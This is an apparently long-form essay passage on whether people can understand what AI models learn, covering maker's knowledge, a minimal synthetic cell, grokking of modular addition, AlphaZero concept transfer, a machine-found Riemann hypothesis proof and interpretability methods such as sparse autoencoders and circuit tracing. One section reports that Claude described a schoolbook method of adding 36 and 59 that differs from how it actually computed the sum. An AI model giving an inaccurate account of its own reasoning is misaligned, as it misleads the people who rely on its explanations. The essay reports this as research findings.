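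Hobbes also underestimated how well we can understand nature. Nobody can build a star, but astronomers know that the Sun shines because hydrogen fuses into helium in its core. They can also work out what would happen under other conditions. A star with ten times the Sun's mass would shine thousands of times more brightly and burn out in tens of millions of years, rather than the Sun's ten billion. The theory also predicts that fusion releases neutrinos, particles that pass through the Sun almost unhindered, and physicists have detected some of them underground. The older theory that the Sun shines by slowly shrinking does not predict those neutrinos, so the detections favor fusion, though Hobbes could still call it only a possible cause.

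Taken literally, Feynman's sentence is false, because people understand stars but cannot make one. If "create" means "derive", it holds up well, since astronomers can calculate a star's brightness and lifetime from its mass and composition. Likewise, few governments could afford to train a frontier AI model, but that alone does not prevent their scientists from understanding one.

### What AI developers make

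Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

Developers thus make the training process as Hobbes's geometer makes a circle, but they make the network more as a brewer makes beer. The brewer chooses the grain, the temperature and the time, and the yeast does the rest. People brewed good beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Their knowledge of the recipe was real and useful, and so is a developer's. Lillicrap and Kording point out that someone who knows the learning rule, the architecture and the goal of training can build new networks for other tasks, while someone with only the finished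 weights can do little beyond the original task. A regulator can therefore expect good answers from a developer about how a model was made and what the company could change next time. If the developer explains why the model gave a particular answer, the regulator should ask for evidence, as she would from anyone else.

Lillicrap and Kording think the gap between recipe and result exists because some skills are much harder to compress than others. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, although people have been writing instruction books for a long time. When researchers tried to shrink networks that recognise photographs, they could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this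 to the amount of arbitrary detail in the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns and children often hold them, and in a famous song they are red. No formula yields these facts, so a network that uses them must store them.

A few quantities can describe a litre of air, whose molecules are interchangeable and keep no lasting record of their past. Lillicrap and Kording point out that brains are different, because each cell may be unique and carry traces of a lifetime. The weights of a trained network are like brain cells in this respect, which weakens the comparison between a large model and a litre of air. A large model may well have no short and complete description.

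But a long description can still be easy to understand. A telephone directory is almost impossible to compress, yet anyone who can use it understands how it works, because the rule for finding a number is short. Researchers have to examine language models to find out whether they divide as neatly into stored facts and short procedures. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording were pessimistic about understanding such networks, but they allowed that people might one day do so.

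### A living cell with unexplained genes

Biologists have also built a working cell without knowing what all its parts do. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute presented JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose genome it had designed and assembled from synthetic DNA. It has 473 genes, fewer than any other bacterium that can grow by itself in a laboratory broth. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, the team could not give a specific function for 149 of them, about 31 per cent.

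The researchers arrived at a working minimal genome by trial and error. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* recounts that they first designed one from what biologists already knew about genes, but it did not produce a living cell. They then took an earlier synthetic bacterium with 901 genes, disrupted its genes by inserting pieces of DNA, and recorded which disruptions the cells tolerated. They found that 432 genes were dispensable and used the results to design a genome that worked. This method somewhat resembles training a neural network, in that the researchers had to test which versions survived but did not need a theory of why.

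The number of poorly understood genes has fallen since 2016. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) report in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* that about 65 of the 149 were complete unknowns in 2016, while biologists could say something general about the other 84, such as what class of reaction a protein assists. Later work explained several dozen, but 56 protein-coding genes still had no useful description. By comparing their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins, Mushegian and colleagues proposed a function or a likely family for 16 of them. Those predictions still need to be tested by experiment, and the other 40 genes remain without a useful description.

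Building the cell did help biologists understand it, because the finished genome gave them a list of parts to explain. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, approached this by asking what functions an engineer would look for in such a cell. But the list can mislead. Some of the genes the cell seems to need resemble genes for toxins or defences against invaders, which should be useless in a clean broth. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that disrupting some of these genes may harm the cell by disturbing neighbouring genes. The experiment would then show that the stretch of DNA matters, even though the protein it encodes might do nothing important.

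### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a machine that people already understand. They used the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed a chip of this design under a microscope and mapped every connection among its 3,510 transistors, so accurately that a simulation could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could record everything that happened in the simulated chip and change anything in it.

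Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The rest mattered for only some games, so a careless researcher might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. But transistors perform small steps in operations such as addition, which one game happens to use at that moment and another does not. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, though none of those that Jonas and Kording singled out directly helped to set it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others.

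None of these methods recovered the explanation of how the chip works that computer science students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Both the engineers who designed the 6502 chip and the people who mapped its circuitry could produce a working version. The engineers started from an account of how the chip should work and worked down to the transistors, so they had maker's knowledge in Hobbes's sense. Someone who has only the map can reproduce everything the chip does but may not be able to explain it. A company that holds a model's weights is in much the same position.

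Jonas and Kording don't claim the task is hopeless. They admit that a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also think that if someone could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. Researchers have guessed the right structure for one very small neural network and tested their guess.

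### Rebuilding an algorithm by hand

A stricter version of Feynman's test would exclude copying the weights or training a new network from the same recipe. To pass, a person would have to state the procedure the network uses and then build a working network from it, choosing the weights herself. Lillicrap and Kording had something like this in mind when they wrote that a useful description would let people construct a network directly, without training. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes an early definition of mechanistic interpretability that describes the same goal, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code". Many researchers now use the term more loosely, for any inspection of a model's internals.

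In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came close to that ambition with a network that adds numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 is 37 more than a full turn. The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 51 comes after 50. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

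By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had come to treat addition as rotation. It turns each number *n* into an angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and then combines two angles using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

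sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A third identity gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

Take 100 + 50 with *k* = 14. After removing full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The first identity gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.86, and the second gives about −0.50. These are the cosine and sine of 210.3 degrees, which is where 37 lies, so 37 scores 1. The trouble is that 45 lies only about three degrees away and scores 0.998, so a little noise in the network's arithmetic could tip the answer the wrong way. The network avoids this by using five frequencies and adding up the scores:

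| Candidate answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

(The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others, which the table ignores.)

Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The weights that encode the input numbers formed regular waves at just six frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only the five in the table. Of the 512 neurons in the main layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. When the researchers replaced the activity of those neurons with values from the formulas, accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss, a measure of error, much higher, while deleting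 everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

These deletions resemble removing transistors from the 6502, but are far more informative because Nanda and colleagues could work out from their proposed algorithm what each deletion should do. Others have also checked the account. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reproduced the result as part of a more general theory, and *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) found that the account satisfied a set of formal axioms for such explanations.

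People can also pass the stricter test for this task. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) used a formula to set the weights of simpler networks for addition modulo 97, without any training. With 512 neurons, these networks answered more than 99.8 per cent of the questions correctly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with cosine weights of this sort becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the number of neurons grows.

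A network that someone writes by hand may differ from the one that training produces. Swaroop's trained networks had learned something close to square waves, which jump between two levels, rather than the smooth cosines that earlier work had led him to expect. He also trained some networks on data in which 30 per cent of the answers were false, and these got only 0.40 per cent of unseen questions right. He then read the main frequencies and phases (the starting points of the waves) from their weights and used them to build new networks with perfect waves. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8 per cent.

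Swaroop concludes that the failing networks already contained a nearly correct algorithm, and the result is good evidence for that. But the rebuilt version describes the behavior of those networks poorly, since they were almost always wrong. Anyone responsible for a network needs to know about its mistakes, and a tidy reconstruction can leave them out. Rebuilding a network by hand therefore shows that we understand it only if the copy fails where the original fails.

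Researchers also disagree about the middle of the procedure. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied networks that add modulo 59, including some with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' network. They argue that the early neurons in such networks simply add a wave for *a* to a wave for *b*, so the neurons' activity depends partly on how far apart the two numbers are. In the earlier account, the network combines the two angles directly at this step. Both accounts include the circles and the frequencies, and both would help someone build a network that adds. But specialists still dispute this step in one of the field's standard test cases, even though the original account had passed many tests.

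### Why large models are harder

Modular addition suits this kind of work unusually well. The task has a short, exact rule, and the relevant trigonometry is centuries old, so the researchers could recognise it in the network. They could also run the network on every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. For most of what a language model does, such as judging whether a question about chemicals is innocent, nobody has a rule to look for. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, much of what it has learned will not reduce to a rule.

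Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their network solved one simple task with a single circuit, while larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Analyzing even the small network took a lot of manual work, and they expected that researchers would need to automate the analysis. Some of what they found does recur at larger scale. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes related circular representations of numbers in larger language models. But addition is an easy place to start, because researchers know the right answer and can guess what a sensible method would look like.

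## Could AI reach results that no human can understand?

People don't need to understand a model to understand a proof or a drug it has found. Kissinger and Schmidt feared that people would end up understanding neither. A result can be hard to understand for several reasons, but most need not be permanent.

Often, nobody has explained the result yet. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough, and physicists did not work out why until 1957.

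Other results have proofs too long for anyone to hold in mind, although a person could check any single step. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to settle whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple was all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. Such a colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Its steps are elementary, but together they do not show why the limit falls where it does.

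A result could also conceivably depend on concepts that human minds cannot form, and then neither time nor teaching would help people understand it. Only a result like that would confirm the claim that AI *inherently* adds to knowledge without adding to understanding.

### Ideas that might be closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that human understanding has limits of this kind. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that property. Monkeys may grasp things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot, so human minds may have limits too. McGinn proposed that we are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argued that introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and the senses show us the brain but not consciousness,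 so neither lets us form a concept of the property that connects them. He did not think this property was miraculous, and a differently built mind might find it simple.

In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar line between problems, which people have some idea how to approach, and mysteries, which remain as obscure as when they were first posed. In one of his examples, rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every junction whose number is prime, because they lack the concept of a prime. His work on language led him to expect limits in humans too. He argued that a child can learn a language from little evidence because the structure of the human brain rules out most of the grammars that would fit that evidence. A structure that makes some things easy to learn makes others difficult or impossible, so a mind without limits would also lack the structure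 that makes learning easier.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people universal explainers. He starts from the result that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program, so people are universal in this sense too. Deutsch holds that explaining and understanding are also forms of computation. Another mind might be faster or remember more, but machines can give us the extra speed and memory, so we could understand anything it could explain. He compares supposing otherwise to believing in the supernatural, because it puts part of the world beyond explanation.

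Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. The employee who did the lender's arithmetic for Ana carried out the whole computation but found nothing in it that Ana would call a reason. Deutsch could reply that if understanding is a program, a human brain can run it. But people can't install programs in their brains. They have to learn, and Chomsky's argument is about what people can learn. Deutsch gives a good reason to doubt that computing power limits what people can understand, but he doesn't show that they can learn every idea.

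A different difficulty for McGinn and Chomsky is that a closed question looks just like a hard one. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying elements in the Sun from its light. We know that the prime-number maze is beyond rats because we can solve it ourselves, but nobody has been able to look at human limits from outside in the same way. AI could make this possible. If a model solved a problem and capable people still couldn't learn the solution after years of serious teaching, McGinn would have his first good example of a closed question.

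### Computations with no short cut

Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, gives a different reason to expect things we cannot explain. He calls a computation irreducible if the quickest way to find its outcome is to carry out every step. His standard example, rule 30, is a row of cells that are each 1 or 0. A cell becomes 1 in the next row if its left neighbour is 1 and both the cell and its right neighbour are 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 and at least one of the other two is 1. A single 1 grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and passes the usual statistical tests for randomness. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether computing a distant entry in that column must take roughly as much work as running the rule that far.

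Wolfram extended the idea to trained networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He trained simple grids of cells by making random changes and keeping those that helped. The grids learned their tasks, but the steps they used looked like an arbitrary jumble. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones happen to fit, instead of using bricks as an engineer would. If large models are like this, there may be no short explanation of how they work.

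That would matter to anyone hoping to deduce a model's whole behaviour from a formula, since often the only way to learn its exact output would be to run it. But irreducibility would not put any result beyond human understanding in McGinn's sense. Rule 30 is a leading candidate for irreducibility, yet one sentence can explain how it works. The limit also applies to machines, so if people cannot predict rule 30's output without running it, neither can an AI. Irreducible systems can also have regular parts, as Wolfram stresses, and the pattern near the left edge of rule 30 is quite orderly. The network that added numbers modulo 113 turned out to have a short description, so researchers have to find out for each network how much of it can be summarised.

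### Learning about the world from an opaque model

People may still learn from a model that has no short description. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that understanding is limited less by a model's opacity than by a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. She compares two opaque networks, one that recognises skin cancer from photographs and one that was supposed to tell people's sexual orientation from their faces. The first can help dermatologists understand the disease because they already had good evidence that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous. No comparable evidence linked faces to orientation, and the second network might have been detecting grooming or camera angles.

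Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that Sullivan's claim depends on what "understanding" means. The claim holds if the word is meant in a weak sense, but then it is a modest one. If understanding requires being able to explain the phenomenon, they argue, our ignorance of the network limits what we can learn from it. They seem to be right about the skin-cancer network. A doctor who reads its result can't say which change in the mole would have led to a different one, and most of what she understands comes from dermatology. But Sullivan's emphasis on independent evidence suggests that scientists can learn more by treating the model's output as a lead and investigating it by other means.

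Kissinger and Schmidt's books cite the antibiotic halicin as knowledge beyond human understanding. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested which of 2,335 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*, then trained a network on the results. The network represented each molecule as atoms joined by bonds, passed information repeatedly between neighbouring atoms, and used the result to estimate the probability that the molecule would work. The researchers then used the network to score a library of 6,111 compounds that others had already investigated as possible drugs. They tested the 99 with the highest scores, and 51 of them stopped the bacteria's growth. Halicin, which had been a candidate for treating diabetes, stood out because its structure was unlike that of known antibiotics. It also worked against infections in mice.

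The network's output did not explain how halicin kills bacteria, so the researchers investigated this in the laboratory. Bacteria keep the inside of the cell less acidic than the outside, and this difference helps to power them. When the team gave bacteria a low dose of halicin, changes in gene activity suggested that the drug was destroying the difference. A dye that responds to the voltage across the cell membrane changed as expected under this explanation. Halicin was also weaker in more alkaline broth, where bacteria depend less on the difference in acidity. The paper that announced the drug included all of these findings. The researchers could study how halicin kills bacteria even though how the network chose it remained obscure.

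Later work also extracted reasons from the networks. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, tested 39,312 compounds, trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more. For molecules that scored well, a search program removed atoms and bonds a few at a time, looking for a small fragment that would still score highly by itself. From such a fragment, a chemist can see what the network responded to and which other molecules should score well. Guided by these fragments, the researchers found a new class of compounds that worked against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in mice. The fragments explained the scores, but the researchers still needed experiments on bacteria to learn how the compounds killed them.

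### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, the other main example in Kissinger and Schmidt's books, offers a more direct test, because researchers have tried to teach people what it learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished its preferred line of play from weaker lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They discarded any concept that patterns from human games could describe equally well. They also tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that lacked it, and kept those that improved its moves in new positions.

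The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each one solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation of the ideas. All four did better on the last set than on the first, though some improved much more than others. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, the players' comments suggested that they explicitly understood some of the thinking behind the moves, but it is difficult to tell how completely.

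The result is preliminary evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows about chess. Each player saw at most a few dozen positions, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which may have excluded the ideas people would find hardest. The study therefore leaves open how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can't learn.

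### The machine-found proofs of 2026

The best evidence comes from mathematics, because a proof-checking program can confirm that a result is correct before anyone understands it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in August that people might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. Such a proof existed by the end of November, though an earlier case that autumn had gone better.

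In October, mathematicians studied in detail an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof was one of 377 results OpenAI announced on a single day. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but this one instead connected existing ideas. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof drew on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas."

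The full Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers thin out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that for any *x* above 2,657 the error is less than (√*x* ln *x*)/(8π), which is about 550 at a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. He proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where this function equals zero lie on a single vertical line. A zero off the line would make the error exceed the bound for some values of *x*.

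On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes what he released: a four-page note that did not contain the proof, and 17,374,215 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

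Mathematicians thus knew, on excellent grounds, that the hypothesis was true before any of them could say why. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, because its special value is that a person can in principle check it without trusting anyone else. They are right that a certificate from Lean doesn't give people that, but "empty" is too strong. As the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of published theorems begin with "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and mathematicians can now drop the "if".

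They also began to see how the argument works. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, sets out the proof in three steps:

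1. An upper bound holds for certain weighted sums over the primes, across stretches of the number line as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sums above that bound, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

A student of number theory could follow this outline and say what would go wrong if a zero were off the line. The last two steps use well-understood methods. The first is the difficult one. It requires chains of about √*x* linked constructions called theta lifts, and the early readable accounts did not cover it fully. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with three AI models, reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Olga Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2 December 2026) gives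 a much shorter derivation but also leaves an essential part of the bound unproved. Another preprint, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is about writing out the broader theorem in full, though people would still need to read even a complete text.

So far, then, mathematicians have mostly learned the shape of the argument and where its difficulty lies. The neuroscientist Tony Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. This is some evidence against the idea that it depends on concepts people cannot form. Alpöge does think that concepts are missing, and McBurnett reports that he takes any serious difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". But he evidently expects people to find better concepts.

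Closure is less likely with a formal proof because every definition in it rests on simpler ones, down to a few axioms that mathematicians already accept, so no single step can be beyond them. They could still fail to see the point of a definition. A model might introduce an object that takes hundreds of lines to define and use it constantly, leaving readers with no idea why anyone would think of it. Repeated failure to shorten or reorganise such a proof would be a warning sign. The Riemann proof shrank dramatically within five days, but the people who shortened it worked with AI, and at 76,000 lines it is still longer than most mathematicians will read.

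A shortage of readers may be a bigger obstacle to understanding than any limit on human concepts. Tao describes how, after a proof is discovered, someone has to verify it, someone has to explain it clearly, and other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work. Eventually, a better proof appears in textbooks. Machines have greatly sped up discovery and verification, but the later stages still depend on experts' time. Tao expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can write readable versions, and readable versions to pile up faster than people can digest them. The Riemann hypothesis attracted guides, maps and rewritten proofs within days because it is famous. A correct proof of a minor theorem may get no such attention and could stay unexplained for good, even though any competent specialist could understand it in a month.

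Tao adds that AI-written text can also be harder to digest. In a paper by a person, readers can tell from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where the author struggled and where they should slow down. A model may present the routine and difficult parts with the same polish. But a readable proof is not necessarily correct. McBurnett describes a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About ninety volunteers and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

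### Krenn's warning about physics

Mario Krenn, who researches AI as a tool for physicists at the University of Tübingen, thinks his field may soon face the same situation. Huckins's excerpt *AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?* (MIT Technology Review, 30 November 2026) reports his view. According to Newsroom America's summary, Krenn expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. He proposes building tools, possibly AI systems themselves, that break a solution into pieces small enough for people to handle.

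One of Krenn's own projects gives some reason for hope. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, worked with him on software that searches for better designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. The early designs looked like a mess to Adhikari's team. After months of work, they found that one of them sent the light around an extra ring, kilometres long, to reduce quantum noise. Russian physicists had described the principle decades earlier.

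Breaking a solution into pieces would help most when the solution is hard to understand because it is long. Someone also has to see how the pieces fit together, as Creel argued about tracing a program step by step. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is already in the smallest pieces possible, so a tool that only divides such a proof adds nothing. Physicists would need a tool that finds larger units whose purpose they can recognise, as Adhikari's team recognised the purpose of the ring. Chess players can practise new ideas on puzzles, but Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent, and that scientists would probably not be satisfied with a skill they could not fully explain to colleagues.

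## How much of a model's workings researchers can explain

A list of a language model's multiplications and additions does not explain how the model works, so interpretability researchers look for larger parts that they can name and then try to show what those parts do. Physicists who studied a machine-designed detector likewise had to find units in it whose purpose they could recognise.

### From recorded activity to a tested mechanism

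Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it correctly answers "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or "Dallas" and "Austin" might have appeared together so often in its training data that it answers without first identifying the state.

To find out, researchers run the model on the question and record its activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. They look for a neuron, or a pattern across many neurons, that is active in texts about Houston or the Alamo and inactive in texts about Ohio. They then trace the connections to see whether a pattern for Dallas activates the one for Texas, and whether the Texas pattern contributes to the answer. Finally, they replace the Texas pattern with one for California and let the rest of the computation run. If the model uses the state to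 find the capital, its answer should change from Austin to Sacramento. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this happened with the company's model Claude.

This counts as an explanation of the model because of the intervention. Researchers can often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's recorded activity, but the model may not use that fact. In the microprocessor experiment, the activity of some transistors tracked the brightness of a dot, even though those transistors did not affect it. An intervention also has to produce the predicted change. Damaging almost any part of a model could stop it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it answer "Sacramento".

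### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Researchers have had the most trouble finding the right parts of a model to study. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but early researchers kept finding neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. In the best-known case, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition. On this view, a network that has to represent more things than it has neurons gives each thing a pattern spread over several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how three things could fit:

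| Thing | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a car, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the number in the car's row and adds up the products. If a picture shows only a cat, the check for a cat gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If it shows a cat and a car, the activities add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The checks then give about 0.5 for the cat, 0.5 for the car and −1 for the boat, which is still enough to identify what is in the picture. If all three are present, the activities cancel out and the network detects nothing. The scheme therefore works as long as few of the things occur at once, which is true of most of what a language model has to represent. But someone who watched only the first neuron would see it react to all three things and could make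 little sense of it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It takes the recorded activity *x* and rebuilds it from a few patterns, chosen from a dictionary that usually has many more patterns than the model has neurons at that point. Call the patterns *d*ᵢ and the strength of each one *f*ᵢ, which is never negative. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a large collection of texts:

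‖*x* − Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term measures how badly the rebuilt activity matches the original. The second adds a penalty for each pattern, equal to its strength multiplied by λ, a number the researchers set. They also fix the length of the patterns, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using longer patterns at lower strengths. In the example above, the autoencoder should find the three rows of the table. With λ at 0.2, it would give a lone cat a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because going from 0.9 to 1 would increase the penalty more than it reduced the mismatch.

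Researchers call the resulting patterns features, and they can recognise what many of them represent, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But the features depend partly on the researchers' choices. A small dictionary may have one feature for dogs where a larger one has a feature for each breed, and the formula doesn't determine which is right. The autoencoder also never rebuilds the activity perfectly, and the part it misses could matter.

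### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Features are only parts, and *Circuit Tracing*, a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to find out how they work together. The researchers build a "replacement model", in which some of the original layers of neurons are replaced by more interpretable components that imitate them. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the answer. They test the graph by intervening in the original model.

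One of the prompts asked Claude to add 36 and 59. Anthropic found that two paths worked on the sum in parallel. One estimated the answer roughly, while the other computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. For example, if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer can only be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down 5 and carry the 1. That method justifies the answer of 95, but it is not how the model worked it out. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points out that people also invent fictitious accounts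 of their own mental processes. A bank that asks a chatbot why it turned down an applicant should therefore check the reply, however sensible it sounds.

Circuit tracing often fails. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published examples come mainly from that quarter. Even in those cases, the method's graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

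The replacement model is an imperfect copy. To trace a particular prompt, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to capture, and a graph that relies heavily on those terms explains little. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so it can't explain why the model draws on them. This is often what someone would want to know, for instance when a model has picked one clause out of a long contract.

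### Words the model has not written

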